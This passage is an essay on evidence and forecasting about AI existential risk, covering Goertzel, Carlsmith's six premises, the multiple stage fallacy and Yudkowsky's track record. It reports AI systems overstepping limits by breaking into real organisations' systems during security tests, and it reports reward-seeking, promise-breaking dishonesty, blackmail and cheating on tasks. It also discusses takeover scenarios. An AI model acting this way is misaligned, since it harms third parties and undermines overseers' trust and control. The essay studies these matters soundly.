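One reader answered that nobody sane would destroy the world as an experiment, so evidence had to include sound reasoning from known physics as well as past experimental results. Physicists relied on such reasoning before the first nuclear test in 1945, when they calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and concluded that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. They could not safely test this, but they understood the physics well and had measured many of the quantities involved.

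The Institute had far fewer measurements to work with. Another reader asked Kruel what he would accept as evidence, and offered some examples. Programs in a contest to predict film ratings had found patterns that made no sense to people. An evolutionary program had designed a circuit that worked only with parts that weren't connected to anything. A chess program had a rating about 400 points above Garry Kasparov's best. Kruel said that this came closer than anything else he had heard, but he doubted that skill at chess meant much for overpowering humanity. Somebody else pointed out that a compiler, which can make other programs run faster, can also be used on itself, and that the gains soon run out.

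These examples all concern the premise that AI will become powerful enough to get its way, not what it would do with that power.

Defenders can also fairly ask a sceptic which step of the argument is wrong, but a layman may be unable to answer even if the argument is bad. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the flaw in the drawings, because the conservation of energy rules out every such machine. No comparable law guarantees that AI will be safe, so a sceptic who can't find the flaw is in a weaker position than the examiner. He still need not accept the conclusion, because a conclusion that depends on several plausible steps can itself be improbable. Kruel made the more practical request that the Institute list its main premises, with references to work by people outside it.

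### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel tried to write such a list himself in his essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which also appeared on the website of the futurist think tank IEET. He knew the Institute well. It had helped fund his AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research there and was still an adviser. He was also trying to build the kind of machine the Institute feared.

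Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

- *A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.* Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring some sympathy with other beings.
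- *Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.* He disagreed, because human values had already changed a great deal over time and seemed fairly robust.
- *Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it.* He thought this possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that level to be gradual.
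- *Such a takeoff would almost certainly go badly unless somebody had proved the design safe.* He had no strong opinion about the odds, which he thought would depend on features of AGI that people had yet to discover.

He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but showing that something is possible is much easier than showing that it is likely. One LessWrong reader thought he had misstated the point about fragile values. The worry was more that programmers would underestimate how hard it was to put good values into a machine than that those values would later decay.

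Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on the current laws of physics, which scientists might revise, and on a mathematical definition of safety that nobody had. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and studying how they behaved. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

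The Institute's supporters feared that one of these early systems might suddenly improve itself and kill everyone. If they were right, the experiment that could best settle the question would be too dangerous to run. Companies have since run something like Goertzel's programme with chatbots and software agents, and no such takeoff has happened. That is some evidence for his view that weak systems are safe enough to study, but much weaker evidence about the more capable systems that he also considered risky.

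### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose residents want to know whether a new chemical plant might explode. An inspector's record of rising pressure in a tank would be direct evidence. If a similar plant had blown up, the residents could argue by analogy. A chemist might make a theoretical argument by calculating that the mixture becomes unstable above a certain temperature. An engineer at the plant might offer expert testimony by saying she wouldn't let her children live nearby.

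Direct evidence from today's AI can show that a particular failure happens and how often under particular conditions, but not, by itself, how a much more capable system would behave. Predicting that also requires a theory of why the failure happens and whether the cause will persist as systems improve. A theory can cover cases nobody has observed, but its conclusion is no more certain than its premises.

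Analogies can suggest what to look for, but they support a prediction only if the two cases share whatever caused the outcome. An explosion at a chemical plant abroad should worry people who live near another plant much less if it involved a chemical that their plant doesn't use. Expert testimony is most useful when the expert knows something that listeners can't check. An engineer who only repeats a chemist's calculation adds little to it.

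In 2010 the case for AI risk consisted mostly of theory and analogy. Kruel wanted direct evidence, Goertzel wanted experiments that would produce it, and the Institute thought the decisive evidence might come too late to use.

### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "This kettle will boil within five minutes" is falsifiable, but "This kettle will boil eventually" is not, because it could always boil later. "AI will one day kill everyone" resembles the second claim, since no number of safe years would contradict it.

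Unfalsifiable claims can be true, but it is hard to justify great confidence in a claim that no observation could count against. Few scientific theories forbid an observation outright, but most make some observations more likely than others, so the likelihood ratio is a more useful test than strict contradiction.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that current training methods give AI dangerous goals. If they do, researchers have a 30% chance of finding signs of such goals this year. If they don't, researchers still have a 10% chance of finding something that looks similar. Her estimate should rise to 67% if researchers find apparent signs and fall to 34% if they don't. The fall is small because the search would probably have found nothing either way, but anyone who would count an alarming result as evidence for a theory must count its absence as at least slight evidence against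 it.

A successful prediction also favors a theory only over rivals that predicted something different. Advocates have pointed out that they expected AGI within a lifetime, and expected it to act as an agent, when most people expected neither. Those predictions could have turned out wrong. But they can't settle a dispute with somebody who also expects powerful AI agents and thinks that people will keep them under control.

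### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The founders of Mechanize hold roughly that position. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The founders have a financial interest in AI, but readers can check their objections for themselves.

The book's central claim is that present training methods will give AI preferences very unlike human ones. Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter defending this claim devotes about 800 words to a conversation between aliens and more than 1,400 to an invented AI company, but includes almost no experiments. They found some evidence in the online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by real AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery and driving users to delusion.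 Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien.

S.K., who answered the essay almost line by line on LessWrong, gave the stranger example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had developed an obsession with spirals. Some Claude models shared the obsession, and nobody could easily explain it. S.K. added that humanlike motives would be little comfort, because ordinary people have joined in genocide. Another reader thought the question of alien preferences was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That is a good reason to worry about AI, but relying on it means giving up the claim that Yudkowsky and Soares were defending.

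Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendly behaviour shows very little about whether it is dangerous, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues disagree. They compare this view to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which they say is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison is a little unfair, because people have long experience of colleagues and none of AI that could turn on them without risk to itself. An AI is more like a job applicant who has spent months with an interview coach. The employer can learn little from her pleasant manner, but it isn't evidence that she is a crook either. If friendliness is uninformative, Yudkowsky and Soares need other evidence to justify such confidence. S.K. argued that an AI that could not survive without people would gain nothing by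 attacking them. This explains why nobody has caught one trying, but it also means that more years without an attack by weak AI would hardly count against the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who love ice cream. They think developers are just as unlikely to get the preferences they train for. Barnett and colleagues think this analogy fails because evolution could shape brains only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine what the system does. They consider this training closer to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

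S.K. replied that societies have also condemned extramarital sex, with less success. Another reader objected more generally that fine control over the numbers does not help if many different sets of values would fit the same training data, since nothing in the training process would then favour the intended set. Researchers can investigate this experimentally by looking for situations in which two sets of values would produce different behaviour.

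The last major premise is that humanity gets only one try. Engineers can test their methods on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must then work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary between the two. They expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems. AI at that stage would be like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They add that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

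Critics of the essay answered that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because at some point an AI will first have a real option of taking control, and no earlier test can fully reproduce that situation. S.K. pointed to the story in *AI 2027*, where the developers miss a fault because they can no longer read the system's reasoning. The two sides disagree about whether failures will stay visible and survivable. A useful sign would be whether safety methods that work on one generation of AI keep working on the next without major repairs.

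### What would change their minds

Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and for specific evidence that seemingly friendly AI is hiding other motives. They accept that flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) are plausible risks because both have happened. They have not said how much cheating, by how capable a system, would make them expect a catastrophe.

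Yudkowsky and Soares are clearer about what supports their view than about what would weaken it. They wrote that the bad behaviour listed in their appendix is just what their theory predicts. Even a reader who thought well of the examples given by the theory's critics could wonder what would follow if the list had been empty. One commenter doubted that an empty list would have changed their minds at all, and if that is right, the list can't be an important reason for their belief.

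Yudkowsky answers such complaints by arguing that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. A physicist cannot say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but can be almost certain that it will have decayed within an hour. Critics reply that physicists have measured many such decays. They prefer the example of an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth and can also say where it should appear in the sky next month. A theory that supports more than 90% confidence in extinction ought to predict at least a few earlier events that rival theories do not.

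One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they would accept only empirical evidence. This is partly unfair, since they spent several pages on the theoretical arguments. But they did call the lack of empirical evidence a severe problem for the book's theory, and a theoretical argument can be sound even if nobody has tested its conclusion.

### Whose standard of evidence?

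Readers of the same forum had a wider version of this argument in early 2026. A Finnish sceptic wrote that people who expected AGI soon had almost no evidence, meaning research that had survived criticism and replication, and that many relied on stories instead. The sceptic had read a parable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book about alchemists who try to make gold from lead, and had assumed that the gold stood for godlike AI, which nobody could make. In fact it stood for alignment, so the same story could be used to support either side.

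The sceptic also distrusted forecasting models built for a particular debate. In the sceptic's city, politicians who want a new railway produce an optimistic budget, and their opponents produce a pessimistic one from the same spreadsheet. The sceptic also complained that people used evidence for one claim as if it supported another, for example by treating better scores on programming tests as a sign that AI would soon do everything else. That general warning is sound, although the example is weaker now that AI has improved quickly in many other fields.

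Another reader asked for a neutral standard of evidence and did not think the critics had one. Sceptics often complained that work on AI risk had not been peer reviewed, but many peer-reviewed findings in other fields have failed to replicate. Medical researchers learn from mice even though mice are imperfect models of people. The reader thought the evidence for short timelines was weak in places but still counted as evidence. The sceptic agreed that peer review did not guarantee a sound result, and said a study should be judged by how well it stood up to criticism afterwards.

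They also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The reader argued that doing nothing is also a decision, and can be a bad one even if nobody has tested the alternative. The sceptic replied that donors have a third option, to fund something that demonstrably works. Both are right, but neither point settles how much evidence is enough. That depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do and how much we would learn by waiting. A family near a rumbling volcano should leave on evidence that would not justify moving the whole city permanently. Similarly, a grant for an experiment needs less evidence than a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

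### A test for reward-seeking

Researchers now have direct evidence on some questions they could only theorize about in 2010. Companies train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader scoring the results. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a system that follows the developers' wishes will behave the same way as one that only seeks a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

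The team, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, gave two copies of a model extra training on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one style of computer code and the users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Both styles work equally well, so a model that switches style to match the grader is probably responding to what it has learned about the grader. The researchers made similar comparisons with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

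They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In another test, a model that had promised its supervisor to be honest could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
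|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version usually broke its promise in this test even before the extra training, so the documents had not made an honest model dishonest. The 9% figure is more revealing because it shows that the model became honest when the grader appeared to reward honesty. This suggests that good behaviour in a test might disappear if it were no longer rewarded.

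This result bears on the premise that AI will pursue goals, specifically on whether training instils the goals developers intend. Alex Turner had warned that the word "reward" makes it seem obvious that AI wants reward. Højmark and colleagues did not rely on the word, and their measurements could have shown no difference. They do not claim to know whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They did not test the finished o3, and their results mainly cover programming tasks. The experiment supports the objection that different goals can fit the same training, but it does not show that those goals would lead to extinction.

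### When tests reached the real world

Other evidence came by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company revealed a fourth case on 9 September, along with a longer assessment. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

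The models were doing security exercises that required finding a secret piece of text. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July Anthropic treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, since the models kept writing that everything around them was a simulation. In September it took a less charitable view. Its researchers restarted the most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5, from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made little difference to its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

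Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it carry on with its task. This looks much like the motivated reasoning that Kunda described in people, though the cause may be different. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

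Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and any model that decided the situation was fake was right.

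The incidents are direct evidence that AI can pursue a goal for many hours despite signs that it is harming strangers. This supports the premise that AI will pursue goals, and the idea that serious harm requires no malice. The incidents also show that AI can break into real systems, which is a small part of the premise that it will be powerful enough to get its way. But Anthropic found no sign that the models hid what they did, worked together or had any aim beyond the exercise, which is slight evidence against the idea that AI will be secretly hostile.

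Barnett and colleagues could fairly point out that the newer models did better and that Anthropic has added tests for this behaviour. Their opponents could point out that the pre-release tests gave no warning and that Anthropic could not find a single cause. Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret the incidents, since it used them to argue for slower AI development, but it also had an obvious reason to play down its own models' faults. It has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

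### Lessons from the apes

In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the methods behind much of the evidence that AI schemes against people. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned some American Sign Language signs, once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers took this for a new word. She may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences, but when he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made.

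Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on AI scheming was repeating several of these mistakes. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often left out control conditions, had no clear theory of what scheming was, and described models' behavior with words such as "pretend" that assume a humanlike mind. Many also belonged to a close community that already expected dangerous AI, which made it easier to see what they were looking for. The critics wanted better experiments, but did not conclude that scheming was impossible.

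A defender can reply that one example is sometimes enough. An engineer who makes a model bridge collapse in a wind tunnel has learned something important, even if she tried forty winds first and can't say how common the destructive one is. She would be wrong only if she reported the collapse as if it happened in every wind. A defender can also say that real understanding behind the behaviour matters less for AI than for apes, because stealing a company's records harms the company whether or not the intruder understands what it is doing.

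But predicting what future AI will do requires knowing why today's AI misbehaves, and the critics' advice is good for finding that out. Højmark and colleagues followed much of it. They compared opposite conditions, included a control, checked their method against models whose training they knew, and labelled their most dramatic transcripts as cherry-picked. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion late, when it admitted that the claims it made in July about what Claude believed, based on what Claude wrote, were too strong.

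### A new argument for the same conclusion

The argument for AI risk has also changed while its conclusion has stayed much the same, as Tom Adamczewski described in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). Early advocates usually imagined a sudden jump in ability, after which one AI would be far stronger than everything else in the world. Their argument depended heavily on this jump, because with gradual progress people would probably catch weaker systems misbehaving first.

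By 2019 many advocates no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Some thought people might gradually hand power to AI with slightly wrong goals. Others worried about malicious users, war between great powers, or permanent dictatorships. Adamczewski found that supporters had worked out these newer arguments in much less detail than the old one. It was often unclear why people could not correct bad goals during a gradual change, or why some of the other dangers were specific to AI.

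Keeping a belief while replacing the reasons for it can be a sign of motivated reasoning, but it can also be a sign of learning. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. He was wrong about what moved them, but geologists later found a better explanation in the spreading of the sea floor, which also accounted for magnetic stripes in the rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. By contrast, some campaigners who blamed autism on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine later blamed a mercury preservative that this vaccine had never contained, and then the number of vaccines that children receive. They continued to believe that vaccines cause autism even though studies contradicted each explanation in turn.

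One test is whether people became less confident after the old argument failed and before they had a good replacement. Another is whether the new argument led to predictions that came true. It also helps to check whether the same people changed their reasons or newcomers brought different ones, because a movement's arguments can change without anyone in it changing their mind.

The newer arguments for AI risk do fairly well on the second test. Advocates who expected gradual progress also expected weaker AI to show recognisable versions of the problem, and the experiments on reward-seeking and the incidents at Anthropic look like examples. MIRI does worse on the first test. It became more certain of extinction even though AI developed in ways its early theory had not anticipated. It had a new reason for pessimism, because Yudkowsky had decided by the early 2020s that alignment research would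 not be finished in time. But the early theory's failure should still have lowered MIRI's confidence somewhat, and it is hard to find where MIRI made that adjustment.

The same tests apply to sceptics. One advocate complained that people who used to say AGI was not coming now say it is coming but won't kill anyone, and call the fear of it unfalsifiable. A sceptic who once felt safe because he thought AGI was centuries away, and who now expects it within ten years, should be more worried unless he has found an equally good new reason to feel safe.

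## Overconfidence, long chains of argument and track records

People can accept the same evidence about AI and draw very different conclusions from it. Yudkowsky and Soares write as if extinction were nearly certain, while others who share most of their premises put the probability at 5% or 10%. At least some of them must be badly wrong about how much they know.

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about 90 of them, and overconfident if it rains on 70. She could also be well calibrated, but not useful, by announcing the local average chance of rain every morning. Forecasters therefore also use measures such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result,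 counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower totals over many days are better.

A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, since one wet day is compatible with both a 90% and a 30% chance of rain. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival would still count against the most extreme ones. If one person gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2040 and another gives 5%, survival until then is 19 times as probable on the second view. But it is only about 1.2 times as probable for someone who said 5% as for someone who said 20%, so survival would do little to settle their disagreement.

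### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of similar extinctions. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids larger than any they have seen strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor called them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

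A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and wars could still hugely exaggerate the risk of rare disasters without her record showing it. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts using Brier scores, or about a hundred million using another common scoring rule.

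They also argued on political grounds that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. They didn't object to forecasts of AI's abilities or its effects on jobs, which people can check.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" are worse than numbers because people understand them so differently. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) imagined someone who puts the risk from AI at about one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped attackers shut down the American power grid for a day, which the person gives a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk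 of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The mistake supports her argument, since nobody could have noticed it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman also wrote that Metaculus's users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while some well-known publications were still predicting that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was good forecasting, but it doesn't show that the same people can estimate the risk of extinction, because wars have many precedents and this question was settled within weeks.

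One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that they make a forecast themselves when they assert that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. Their thought experiment is also about very small probabilities. It gives good reason to distrust forecasts that distinguish 1% from one in a million, but a forecaster who keeps giving 90% to events that rarely happen will soon have a visibly bad record.

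### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can also break a prediction into steps, so that other people can see where they disagree. An argument that needs every step to be true is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If six independent steps each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 53%. That chance falls to 26% at 80% each and to 8% at 65% each. Critics use this conjunction argument against advocates who defend each step as likely and then treat the conclusion as likely too.

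The best-known attempt to estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises came from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who believed the risk was serious. He worked on a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the beliefs behind its grants. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled that the team wanted to explain the staff's reasoning so that a thoughtful reader who distrusted them could follow it and tell them where they had gone wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier premises were true.

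| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
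| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith treated the figures as very uncertain. When he tried low and high probabilities for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI, which probably affected his judgement in ways he couldn't correct.

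In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, and the following year he explained one reason in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had given a 65% chance that such AI would exist by 2070, so a total risk of 5% implied a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it did exist. When he tried to imagine facing a machine that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than those odds implied.

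He wrote that a consistent reasoner should never see more than a 50% chance that one of their probabilities will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise their expected future probability would be higher than their present one, and they should raise the present one immediately. The rule also applies to sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand but sees a 10% chance of becoming seriously worried after the next few AI models should already be more worried.

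### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is itself misleading. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, compared with 25% by Silver's method.

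Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, identified three mistakes people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had gone well. A candidate who has won four contests he was expected to lose is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of winning the fifth is much better than 50%. People also avoid probabilities like 95%, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so adding stages can make almost anything look improbable. And they leave out other ways of reaching the same result.

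The mistake about learning can be very large. Suppose six steps all depend on one hidden fact, such as whether it is hard to control what an AI wants, and there is an even chance that it is hard. Each step has a 95% chance of being true if it is hard and a 35% chance if it isn't. Each step then has a 65% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 8%. The correct answer is 37%, because the steps tend to be true or false together. Someone who calculated this properly would give 65% to the first step, 79% to the second if the first is true, and about 95% to the last if all the others are true, and would probably feel reckless giving that last figure.

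Nate Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people who want to sound reasonable give each step about 50%, they will arrive at 1 in 64 (1.6%) with six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% fell between the two, and Soares suspected that the method had produced it. His own estimates gave 69% for the six premises and 77% for a shorter version.

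Soares showed that one can also make survival look improbable. Suppose survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who cautiously gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% will conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for example if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. This is a good objection, but Soares was making the same kind of objection to him.

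Eli Lifland, a forecaster, raised a similar worry in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He complained that Carlsmith asked what would have to go wrong, and said readers should also ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

### When to multiply

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments really do have many independent parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Doing this well requires dividing an argument where it naturally divides.

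Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay disliked the word "fallacy" because people could use it to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who multiplied about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and at least one reader thought he hadn't made the mistakes Yudkowsky described. Another reader, who had taken part in a large forecasting project, said its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

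Conversely, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many ways for an event to happen can make it seem too likely. Suppose an advocate lists six independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance, which many people will feel is already a modest figure. The chance of at least one is then 47%. If each really has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 11%.

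Multiplying probabilities is sound when the conclusion needs every step and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Carlsmith's premises largely meet the first condition. He could think of ways for AI to take power without all of them, but didn't believe they made up more than half of the risk. It is less clear that his numbers meet the second condition, and he told Soares that he was considering a stronger link between AI doing a trillion dollars of damage and AI taking over completely.

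The steps are more useful for locating the disagreement than for settling it. Soares's total was about 13 times as high as Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. Soares gave 90% to the premise that making AI safe is difficult and 95% to the premise that serious damage would grow into total loss of control, while Carlsmith gave each 40%. These two premises are the most useful ones to study for a reader with limited time. Carlsmith expected people to learn from smaller disasters, while Soares thought that AI able to do so much damage would usually be able to kill everyone, and that governments would waste any warning they got.

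Some people have replaced each number with a range. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, combined many people's uncertainty about such steps and put the best estimate at about 1.6%. He thought averages were misleading, because we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. A donor should still care about the average, even if he is right. If nine equally plausible worlds have a 1% risk and a tenth has a 60% risk, the typical risk is 1%, but a donor who doesn't know which world she lives in faces a risk of about 7%.

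Carlsmith's first two premises now need much less guesswork, because companies already sell AI agents and spend heavily to improve them. A reader who is now sure of both, and keeps Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the rest, gets an overall probability of about 10% without having learned anything new about whether such AI is dangerous.

### Doubting oneself

The complaint about Yudkowsky's certainty is much older than these calculations. In August 2010 multifoliaterose followed the post on the Institute's public manner with *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, which argued that people naturally exaggerate their own importance and that Yudkowsky wasn't correcting for this enough. Multifoliaterose gave him less than a one-in-a-billion chance of playing a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project.

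The general advice is good, but the figure is far too confident. About 7 billion people were alive at the time, so if even a dozen of them were going to play such a role, someone picked at random would have had a better chance than that. Yudkowsky's chance should have been higher still, because he was working on the problem full time when almost nobody else was. Doubters can be as badly calibrated as believers, and a very small probability may sound modest when it is overconfident.

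The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a more careful case in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023). He was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because of how people find and spread arguments. As with the motivation gap, worried people look harder for reasons to worry, so their community hears a biased sample of arguments even if nobody is dishonest.

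Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI will be catastrophic and ten equally good arguments that it won't, and each should double the odds in its favour. A listener who started at even odds and heard all twenty would end at even odds. If the community has found only eight on one side and two on the other, she will move to 64 to one, even if she checks every argument and finds nothing wrong.

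She can't know how many arguments nobody has looked for, so Sempere's point gives her a reason to move away from near-certainty but no way to work out how far. He still considered the risk important, and he admitted that putting a feeling of unease into words can turn into rationalising it. He was also reacting to views he had met around MIRI and LessWrong between 2016 and 2019, and he thought it possible that nobody still held them.

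### Yudkowsky's old predictions

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, starting with three examples. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected molecular machines to arrive suddenly by 2010 and probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his own small team might create an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he was confident that one small project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power.

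Garfinkel also made some less clear-cut complaints. One was that Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive even though they had large gaps. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

He called the examples cherry-picked, and later said he should also have explained how he found them. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident prediction had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He decided to write about this after Yudkowsky published an essay in 2022 implying that humanity was almost certain to die soon. He used the examples that came to mind first, and suspected that a thorough search would have found some successes.

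How much a forecaster's failed predictions show depends heavily on how many predictions he made. Someone who makes 30 predictions at 70% confidence should get about nine wrong. Three failures would be damning if he had made only three such predictions, but ordinary if he had made 30.

Some readers objected that it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by beliefs he had held when he was barely an adult, and one compared those beliefs to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it, and that Yudkowsky's old prediction closely resembled his current one. Others thought that Hanson's expectations had turned out no better, because a few very general AI systems now do many kinds of work that he had expected specialised programs to do.

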